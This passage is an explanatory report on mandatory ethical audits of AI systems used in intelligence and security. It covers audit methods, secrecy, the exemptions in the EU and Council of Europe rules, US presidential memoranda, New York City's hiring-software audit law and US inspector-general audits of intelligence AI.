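# Mandatory ethical audits of AI systems used in intelligence and security

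## What an AI audit is, and where the law exempts security systems

An ethical audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured examination of the system and how people use it against written standards. An auditor independent of those responsible for the system conducts the audit and reports the findings. The word "ethical" refers to the standards, which cover rights, fairness, proportionality and human responsibility as well as legality and performance. Auditors have long examined company accounts and public spending in much the same way. Auditing AI is a recent practice and has gone furthest in civilian fields such as hiring.

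Intelligence services and armed forces use AI too. *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (Horsley, 2024), a survey by New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, lists counter-terrorism, cybersecurity, organised crime, disinformation and processing large bodies of data among its uses. Mistakes in this work can deprive people of their liberty or their lives, and those people may never learn that software was involved. That is a good reason to make audits compulsory, but the main laws that require anyone to examine AI exempt security systems, and the agencies have a real reason not to publish how their tools work.

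### The parts of an audit

A border agency might use software to rank arriving travellers for extra questioning. The *object* of an audit is whatever the auditor examines, which could be the ranking model alone or the model together with the officers who act on its rankings. If the model is sound but officers use it carelessly, the agency would pass the narrower audit and fail the wider one. The *criteria* are the written standards, such as a rule that an officer must read a traveller's file before stopping them. The *evidence* consists of logs, interviews, documents and test results. A *finding* is the result of comparing evidence with a criterion, for example that the officer never opened the file in four of ten sampled stops. A *recommendation* is a change the agency should make. In the *follow-up*, the auditor returns some months later to check whether the agency made the change, because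 an agency can accept every recommendation without acting on any.

The usefulness of an audit depends largely on how precise its criteria are. Horsley compares several ways of governing AI and notes that detailed rules can be enforced consistently but are rigid, while broad principles adapt to new technology but are hard to enforce because each organisation interprets them for itself. An auditor can test compliance with the rule about reading the file, but can only offer an opinion on whether an organisation meets the principle "use AI responsibly".

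Several other exercises resemble an audit and are often called one. A developer's own testing may use the same techniques, but the people who built the system choose the tests and judge the results. In an impact assessment, the organisation that wants the system records its purpose, expected benefits and likely harms before launch. An auditor may later use this document as evidence and check whether the predicted harms occurred. Certification is a formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a standard. It may be based on an audit, but the certificate contains only the verdict, without the findings or any information about problems the standard did not cover.

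In the border example, a legality audit need only check whether the agency had the legal power to feed airline booking records into the model, and a performance audit whether travellers at the top of the ranking turn out to be smugglers more often than those at the bottom. Even if the system passes both, it may still be unacceptable that half of the people officers stop come from one small community, or that no named official answers for a wrongful detention. An ethical audit has to examine these problems as well.

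*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021), an influential paper by Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, describes such auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. They want audits to be continuous, because models and their surroundings change after launch, and to cover the whole system instead of the code alone. Their method does not supply the principles, however, and they are mainly interested in what organisations do beyond what the law requires. An intelligence service that wrote lax principles for itself would therefore pass easily. For a mandatory audit to be meaningful, someone outside the service has to write the criteria.

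### Who audits, and what they can see

Internal auditors work for the body they examine. They hold the right clearances, know the systems and can start immediately, but their careers depend on the people whose work they judge. *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, a proposal for reform in the United States published by Just Security, contends that agencies' civil liberties offices too often become captive to the agency or are sidelined within it.

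An outside firm hired by the organisation it audits is not under that organisation's command, but it depends on it for payment. The organisation chooses the firm, agrees the scope of the audit and decides whether to hire the firm again. If the organisation is a security agency, the firm also needs its permission to see any secret material.

An independent public authority has its own budget and a legal right to information. One example is the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that dates from 2007 and reviews counterterrorism programmes. It can demand classified documents and speak to agency staff, but its resources have never matched these powers, so it would probably struggle to inspect AI models even with a legal right to do so. According to Just Security, the board had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget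 that year of $12.3 million. Counterterrorism spending in 2018 was an estimated $175 billion. Only the chair served full time, vacancies often stopped the board from operating, and it had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programmes since it was created.

Some offices don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. A US inspector general, for example, works inside the department it audits but reports to both Congress and the department's head.

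The auditor's access to the system matters as much as the auditor's independence. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. That is enough to test whether changing only the place of birth in a travel record changes its ranking. Reading the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, would not reveal this unless someone also ran the model. The agency's paperwork would at best record what somebody expected to happen.

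*White-box access* also lets an auditor inspect those parameters and run the model under altered conditions. The auditor could then test whether the model has inferred a traveller's religion from names, diet requests and travel dates, and whether suppressing the internal signal for religion changes the ranking. Outputs alone may suggest that the model makes this inference, but they cannot show where in the model it occurs.

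*Contextual access* means access to what surrounds the model: training data, documents, logs, staff and records of use. Without it, an auditor cannot learn whether officers checked anything else before they acted on a high ranking, or who decided which past travellers counted as "suspicious" in the training data. Some researchers argue that black-box access is not enough for a serious audit. The case for contextual access is at least as strong in an ethical audit, because so many of the criteria concern people.

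Existing legal rights of access are poorly suited to AI audits. The US oversight board's right covers documents and personnel, and the Just Security contributors want Congress to state explicitly that an AI overseer may also obtain underlying data, models, and details of training and testing. They also want that access to extend to private developers, who may hold much of what an auditor needs.

### Secrecy and findings that outsiders can check

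Governments classify information by the damage its disclosure could do, and give access at each level only to people they have vetted. Under the need-to-know rule, even a vetted person may see a particular secret only if their duties require it. Agencies also keep their most sensitive programmes in separate compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access. Clearance and the skill to examine a model may therefore belong to different people. An auditor with access to the model's compartment may also have no right to see the intelligence reports used to train it, if those are held in another compartment.

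Reporting the findings is even harder. Suppose the auditors find that the border software overlooks travellers who change passports in a third country. If they publish the finding with the test cases, outside experts can check it and members of parliament can question the agency about it, but smugglers can also learn how to avoid detection. If the auditors report only that they found a weakness and that the agency is dealing with it, they don't help smugglers, but the public has to take their word for it, including how serious the weakness was.

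Some audit findings are riskier to publish than others. Details of a system's blind spots, thresholds and input data would directly help someone evade it. It is much less clear how a smuggler could use the finding that officers skipped the file in four stops out of ten, or that the agency kept no logs. Much of an ethical audit deals with this kind of conduct, so the need to protect a model's workings does not by itself justify keeping the whole report secret.

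Even blacking out sensitive passages, the standard remedy, has become less dependable. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) told agencies to reconsider their protections because AI systems had proved able to extract previously inaccessible insight from redacted and anonymised data. An adversary with a good model may therefore learn more from a redacted report than its censors intended.

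Another danger is that overseers accept secrecy too readily. Critics of the US oversight board, including one of its own members, faulted it for not seeking declassification of its report on XKeyscore, a National Security Agency surveillance programme. The Just Security contributors would require an AI overseer to seek declassification of its reports and to challenge secrecy markings it thinks excessive.

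Secrecy also weakens the usual alternative to an audit. A person wronged by a civilian agency's software may receive a notice, complain and sue, and the lawsuit can make documents public. In national security, as the same contributors point out, people rarely receive notice or remedies, and the government uses secrecy to resist review by the courts. An audit may then be the only time anyone outside the programme examines the error.

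### The European exemptions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI by level of risk. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, law enforcement and justice. According to Horsley's summary, the Act sets requirements for these uses on quality, transparency, human supervision and security, and requires evaluation before use and during the system's life. Article 2 exempts AI systems in so far as any type of entity markets, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also exempts systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, left the exclusion in place.

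The preamble to the EU AI Act (2024) justifies exempting military and defence uses by citing the article of the Union's founding treaty under which national security remains each member state's responsibility. It adds that defence policy is subject to public international law. This argument concerns who should regulate such systems and does not show that they need no regulation. It leaves the matter to national parliaments, which may or may not have acted.

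The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a security service and an ordinary police force share a tool, the Act still covers the police use. The imaginary border agency could not claim the exemption on the ground that its software might also catch spies.

The Act's wording appears to exempt a private contractor as fully as the ministry that hires it. But Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, points to case law of the EU's Court of Justice. Under that case law, when a state pursues national security by imposing obligations on private firms in a field that EU law touches, EU rules apply and the court can review the measure. A government that compels a company to run an AI system on its customers' data may therefore be less able to rely on the exemption than one that runs the system itself.

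The other European text is a convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. Two of its provisions come close to what an auditor would want. Article 16 obliges states to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to keep documentation. Article 14 calls for information about systems that could significantly affect human rights to go to bodies with authority to see it. Under Article 3, however, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence at all (Council of Europe, 2024).

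Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the national security provision as a blanket exemption, which slightly overstates it. A state may choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services, and the text records an understanding that exempt activities will still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The difference may be small in practice, because Article 3 provides nobody to check whether states honour that understanding. Some signatories have also not ratified the convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, but lists Canada, Israel and Japan as signatories only.

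### The American rules and the memorandum of 2024

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. Its memorandum M-24-10, of March 2024, required minimum precautions for AI that could affect people's rights or safety, including notice to individuals and a chance to contest a decision, but exempted national security systems. OMB has since replaced it with memorandum M-25-21, which also exempts them. The legal definition of a national security system covers systems used for intelligence work, military command and weapons, as well as any system that agencies must protect at all times because it holds classified information, so a system can be exempt solely because of the classified information it holds.

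President Biden tried to close this gap on 24 October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25, which ordered a public companion framework to serve as the national security counterpart to OMB's rules. The resulting *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) and OMB's rules were together meant to cover every federal use of AI.

The framework banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, or to carry out actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear weapons without human involvement. It presumed other uses to be "high-impact" if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. These included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or an insider threat, if the label could affect the person's safety,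 liberty, job or immigration status. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Defense Department directive.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to take a series of steps:

- write a risk and impact assessment, and drop the system if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks that remained
- test it in realistic conditions
- look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, where applicable, and mitigate those that could lead to unlawful discrimination
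- train operators and guard against over-reliance on the machine
- obtain, "to the extent practicable", an evaluation by a reviewing authority not directly involved in the system's development.

Agencies also had to monitor the system once it was in use and send the White House a yearly inventory of high-impact uses. Their privacy and civil liberties officers, or equivalent officials, had to report at least once a year. These reports had to be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex where necessary.

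These audit criteria were usable and covered legality, performance and ethics, but the rules on who could do the audit were weak. The evaluator had to be independent only of the development team, so an agency could meet every requirement without anyone outside it seeing the system. The framework suggested that the agency's Chief AI Officer could do the independent evaluation, although that officer's duties included promoting AI and removing barriers to its use. The same officer, or someone the officer designated, also chaired the board that received the evaluation. The officer could waive any of the minimum practices for up to a year at a time, with renewals, on grounds that included an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the White House within three days, and departments had to publish yearly totals.

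The framework is no longer in force. Agencies had 180 days to begin following its minimum practices, a deadline that fell in April 2025, three months into the next administration. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but the framework existed only to carry out the old one, and it is hard to see what else "associated guidance" could mean.

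In its place the White House ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. OMB was to write it jointly with the Committee on National Security Systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* treats that committee's governance as a matter of cybersecurity. The policy was to match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". No published version had come to light by early December 2026. The policy may exist unpublished, because the order, unlike Biden's order for the framework, does not require publication. Agencies' internal rules from the Biden period may also survive for now, since under the order agencies are to revise their own policies only after the new guidance arrives.

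Observers disagree about whether the change loosens or tightens safeguards. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, dismisses the references to civil liberties as lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order as part of a turn towards caution after the administration had given technology firms a relatively free hand.

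The text partly supports each of them. It forbids the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, requires testing and evaluation, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. But its public part does not require independent evaluation, an inventory of high-impact uses or an unclassified report on oversight. Unless the missing policy restores what the order removed, the order weakens an audit arrangement that was already weak.

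A president could undo the framework in one sentence because, like its successor, it was an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It also stated expressly that it created no right enforceable in court. A statute would be harder to remove, since a president cannot repeal one without Congress.

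## New York City's hiring-software law: a mandatory audit in practice

In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI software that screens people for jobs and promotions. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law took effect in July 2023 and has now been in force for more than three years. Government secrecy cannot explain any failures of the law, because none of the software is classified, the auditors need no clearance, and the results are supposed to go on public websites.

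### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies to screen candidates in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must ensure the audit is done, even though most employers rent the software from the vendor that built it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results before using the tool and tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a separate violation.

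The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and set out its detailed requirements in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor is not independent if it has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it also may not have an employment relationship with, or a financial interest in, the vendor or any employer that wants to use the tool. These conditions exclude obvious insiders, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

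The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also state how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

The law doesn't cover all hiring software. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human recruiter's. An employer that weighs a candidate's score and interview equally is therefore exempt, but would be covered if it gave the score slightly more weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and job seekers have no way to check.

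### The impact ratio

The calculation at the centre of the audit is simple. For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor first works out each group's *selection rate*, which is the share of its applicants who go forward. The *impact ratio* compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software selects 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

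US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. One of the department's worked examples, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

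A useless tool can also get a good ratio. Software that chose candidates by lottery would get a ratio close to 1 for every large group. The ratio does not measure accuracy or validity, which in hiring means whether the people a tool favours turn out to be better at the job. The law also doesn't require figures on age or disability, so the audit results could look excellent even if the tool rejected nearly everyone over fifty.

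For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for women selected for interview is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, which the published audit would not show.

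The data are often incomplete as well. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024, and 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that every unidentified applicant belonged to the group in question, and that the tool had either rejected or selected them all. In the example with 30 women selected out of 100, 20 unidentified applicants would put the women's selection rate between 30/120 and 50/120, and their impact ratio between 0.63 and 1.04. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the assumption is extreme, but even when they gave the unidentified applicants the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

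An auditor with too little real data may use "test data" instead, for which the rule sets no standard. In at least one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number generator. This would produce respectable ratios for almost any tool, because the tool plays no part in them. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, trace such problems to the rule itself, which largely leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

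### What outsiders could find

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for the required documents as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

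Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

The students found no audit on the websites of about 95% of the employers, but that does not establish how many broke the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of software, or may have decided that its use falls outside the law's definition. It may have emailed its notices, which the students never saw because they did not apply for the jobs, or posted the documents somewhere hard to find. It may also not have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and kept the result private.

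Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law, because only the employers know whether it covers them. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Some evidence suggests that employers hold back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. By the researchers' calculation, a year of fines under the law comes to at most $547,500, and a discrimination suit can cost much more. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 may therefore decide that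 risking the fine is cheaper than publishing evidence against itself.

The results look less favorable in the later and larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because each audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is low. The researchers still found published audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

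### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources when the law passed. She said the department had received few complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

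In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

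The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. No tribunal has confirmed these violations. The sample also favored compliant employers, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

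Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these bias audits, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread. The second reason is weak because an agency that waits for complaints and cannot tell which employers the law covers would see little evidence of non-compliance, however common it was.

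The law appears not to have changed in 2026. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, describe the same three duties that the department described in 2023: the yearly audit, the published summary and the notice. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change private employers' duties.

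Enforcement may be changing faster. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more funding, more staff and a more aggressive approach across the department. It is not yet clear how much of this will extend to hiring software.

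### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Some critics think a narrow audit can do harm by lending approval to a system the auditor has barely examined, which researchers call "audit washing". When the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law has never required. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, although the published version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards when the race or sex of most applicants was missing from the data. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on anything.

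A job seeker who reads "passed" will probably assume that someone checked whether the tool works and treats people fairly. Without the audit, they might have been suspicious. The company can also show the result to a regulator or a court. On this view, a weak audit can be worse than none, because it uses up the political will to act on hiring software while changing the software little.

The opposing argument is that even a weak duty makes companies measure things and keep records. Wright and colleagues criticize the law severely but still think it pushes employers to ask what their tools do and whether they need them. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The records have also helped the law's critics. Nobody could have discovered the random scores, the missing data or the 17 potential violations if no employers had published their audits.

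Legislators can also expand an audit requirement once it exists. Gerchick and colleagues propose ten changes for future laws, including a central public archive of audits, tests for more groups, better access for auditors, and rules on how an auditor reaches an overall verdict. They would also require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, which would be much better than having to search hundreds of careers pages for audits.

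The argument from records is convincing. The hope that the law's scope will widen has less support so far, since it covers no more in 2026 than when it took effect. Connecticut's new law on hiring software, which applies from October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but requires notices instead of bias audits. Illinois banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, which at least sets a standard for the outcome. Audits can also give false reassurance, but this comes largely from what companies and auditors claim about the results. A law could require every summary to list what the auditor did not test, at almost no cost.

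### What would carry over to secret systems

Letting organizations decide whether an audit rule covers them would be an even bigger problem in intelligence than in hiring. Under the White House's 2024 framework, agencies judged for themselves whether a use of AI was high-impact, much as New York's employers judge whether the law covers them. A determined student can at least search a New York employer's website, but an intelligence service does not publish a list of its tools, so an outsider could not count the ones that comply. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns data about job seekers into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. The same approach would suit a security agency, which could otherwise avoid an audit by saying that its analysts always make the final decision.

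If security agencies hired private firms to audit them, the auditors' financial dependence on their clients would be a greater problem than it is in hiring, because few firms have staff with security clearances and those few would rely heavily on the same customers. Publicly funded auditors can avoid this problem. The state pays for the Comptroller's office, which does not need repeat business from the bodies it audits, and governments already have similar public auditors for their security agencies.

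New York's metric would mislead if a security agency copied it unchanged, with or without secrecy. Being selected is good for a job applicant, but being selected by a threat-scoring system may lead to questioning or detention. Suppose such a system flags 4% of one community and 1% of another. Dividing each rate by the highest gives the second community a ratio of 0.25, which in a hiring audit would mark it as the disadvantaged group, although the first community bears the burden. Even with the comparison reversed, the ratio would not show how many of the flagged people were harmless.

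Of the law's features, enforcement by complaint would transfer least well to secret systems. Job applicants in New York know that they applied and were rejected, and they have a right to notice that software was involved, yet hardly any have complained. People flagged by a secret system rarely receive any notice, so a regulator that waited for complaints would have almost nothing to investigate. An auditor of secret systems therefore needs the power, the staff and the duty to start inspections without a complaint.

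## What United States government auditors have examined in intelligence and defence AI

Section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's 18 intelligence organisations, to write policies on how those organisations buy, build and use AI. The policies must set minimum guidelines for evaluating models, including "the manner in which models should be audited, as necessary", and the types of document an auditor should receive. With such a list, an agency would know in advance that it had to hand over training records or test results, and the auditor would not have to negotiate for each file.

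Other parts of the section set requirements that an auditor could check. The Director must set conditions for monitoring models continuously and for retraining or retiring those that perform badly. Agencies must have written performance objectives, which they can enforce by contract when an outside company supplies the model. They must also document any artificial data used to train a model, and the Director must specify when they should test models against attacks.

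The phrase "as necessary" seems to weaken the section by letting the Director decide whether a model needs an audit at all, and nothing requires the auditor to be independent of the people who run the model. The overall purpose of the policies is to "accelerate and increase the adoption" of AI.

Congress added the passage on audits in December 2023 and gave the Director one year to write the policies. It is unclear whether the Director has done so. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the Director's office was drafting a directive on AI in September 2024. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) adds that a draft policy had recently begun to circulate. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OIA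 Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025) reports that the Director had consulted agencies about AI policies but had not issued any, though its evidence predates the deadline.

None of these audits records a final version of the policies. The law does not require the Director to publish them, so they could be in force but secret, in which case the public still could not tell what auditors of intelligence models are supposed to check.

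### Two sets of principles

In the meantime, an auditor could use two older, public sets of principles as criteria. The Director's office published one for the intelligence agencies in July 2020. Under its principles, staff should respect the law and act with integrity, ensure transparency and accountability, and maintain objectivity and equity. They should also keep AI centred on people, make it secure and resilient, and draw on science and technology.

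The Pentagon adopted its own five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. An auditor cannot test these principles directly but can turn each into a check. The table does this for an imaginary program that picks out military vehicles in drone footage.

| Principle | What the Pentagon means by it | A check an auditor could make |
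|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Find the officer who approved the program and ask which test results they saw |
| Equitable | Staff take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Compare how often the program mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones in different regions |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit | Pick 20 alerts at random and trace each to the footage and the version of the model |
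| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and staff test it for those uses throughout its life | See whether units use the program at night when staff tested it only by day |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | Have an operator shut the program down during an exercise |

Traceability matters most to an auditor, because the other four are hard to examine without it. For example, if nobody kept the footage behind an alert, nobody can tell whether the alert was a mistake.

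Neither set of principles specifies a maximum error rate. A unit that chose its own could call the program reliable even if the program mistook one in five tractors for missile launchers, so someone independent of the program would have to set the limits.

### The audits Congress ordered in 2022

Congress ordered audits of the intelligence agencies' AI work before it asked for rules on how to do them. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023, the annual defence policy law, required the inspector general of every intelligence agency to complete one by December 2024. The inspectors general had to assess their agencies' progress in adopting AI "in a timely manner", and whether those efforts were consistent with the Director's guidance, including the ethics principles. They also had to report which provisions of the act the agencies had carried out and what was holding up "accelerated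 adoption". Most of these requirements concern speed, and only the one about the Director's guidance has much to do with ethics.

The Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI and a small intelligence office inside the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The auditors interviewed officials and read policies and the agencies' replies to the Director's office. They found the FBI at an early stage but credited its initiative. The FBI had published an AI policy in October 2024 and was compiling its first full inventory of AI uses, including those on national security systems.

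The FBI also had an AI Ethics Council, set up in 2021. A team that wants to take an AI project beyond research must submit a form describing its purpose, benefits, risks, effect on privacy and plans for monitoring. The council then meets the team and votes. If the team cannot show that the project meets the ethical requirements, it must revise its plan or drop the project.

From January 2022 to July 2024, the council approved 20 uses of AI, taking an average of 40 days for each. In 2024, the FBI paused all but urgent reviews because the government kept issuing new rules on AI. By July, 17 proposals had been waiting for an average of 173 days, the oldest for 302. The FBI planned to resume reviews in January 2025.

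The council did not originally review AI on national security systems. The FBI extended its reviews to these systems because it expected President Biden's 2024 memorandum to require this. President Trump has since rescinded that memorandum, so the wider coverage now seems to depend on the FBI's own policy.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported the delays but did not review the council's process in full. Its auditors also did not check whether the software in any of the 20 approved uses worked as described on the form. This was probably the best opportunity in any of these audits to test a model, because the auditors could have taken their criteria from the form.

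FBI officials said in interviews that commercial software may contain AI the vendor has not mentioned, a problem that reading forms would have missed. The FBI cannot be certain whether a product contains AI without a full list of its components, which vendors rarely supply. Its staff may therefore be using AI that the council never reviewed and that is missing from the inventory.

The DEA office had one AI tool, which another intelligence agency had built and vetted. It sorts and summarises open-source foreign reporting on drugs. The office's staff were producing about 800 intelligence products a month without automation, and the auditors thought the office should look harder for ways to use AI.

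The inspector general made five recommendations, none of which concerned the accuracy of a model or its effect on the people it was used on. The FBI and the DEA should each finish working out how AI could improve their intelligence work and send Congress a report that had been due in June 2023. The FBI should also delegate certain contracting powers.

Both agencies accepted all five recommendations, and the inspector general marked them "resolved", meaning that the agencies had agreed to act. A recommendation is "closed" only after the auditors have seen proof that the agency did so, and none had been closed when the report came out.

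The Energy Department's auditors examined its Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, mainly by interviewing staff and reading documents. The office had fully met one of 13 requirements in the act, by appointing an official to lead its AI work. It used AI from other agencies and planned to introduce some of its own, but had no AI policy. Its chief information officer had no experience of introducing AI and intended to rely on ordinary IT controls.

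The audit excluded AI that the department's national laboratories develop with money from other intelligence agencies. These laboratories have some of the country's strongest scientific staff, so the exclusion may have left out the department's most advanced intelligence models. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General recommended that the audited office send Congress its overdue report, keep seeking money for AI and train its officials. Managers agreed and planned to submit the report by the end of February 2025.

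At the Treasury, the auditors had even less to examine because its intelligence office had no AI. They found that the office had sent its report to Congress 33 days late and was 402 days late in naming an official responsible for one of the act's provisions. They recommended only that the office write a procedure setting out who handles such legal duties, which it expected to finish by the end of March 2025. The audit was published in April 2025, more than three months after the deadline Congress had set.

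The auditors examined policies, inventories and plans in all three departments, but none of the auditors describes running a model or measuring its errors. It made sense to begin this way, because nobody can audit a system that is missing from the inventory. But an agency could have done well on everything they checked while using a model that regularly flagged innocent people. It is unclear whether the agencies have since carried out the nine recommendations.

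The most useful common finding was that departments were often waiting for the Director of National Intelligence. Ten of the 15 provisions that applied to the FBI and the DEA office depended on the Director acting first, as did 11 of Energy's 13. Treasury officials said the Director had consulted them on only two of the 16 provisions that called for consultation or coordination. But each inspector general had authority over one department and could not make recommendations to the Director, whose office was causing much of the delay.

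### Ten projects at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's inspector general has reported on civilian harm, but the most detailed recent review of how the department governs AI comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its effort to put the five principles into practice.

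In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defence set out six "tenets" for this effort, covering subjects such as governance, staffing and requirements for new systems. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks, which the Pentagon calls lines of effort. It left most of the work to the armed services and defence agencies, with guidance from the department's central AI office.

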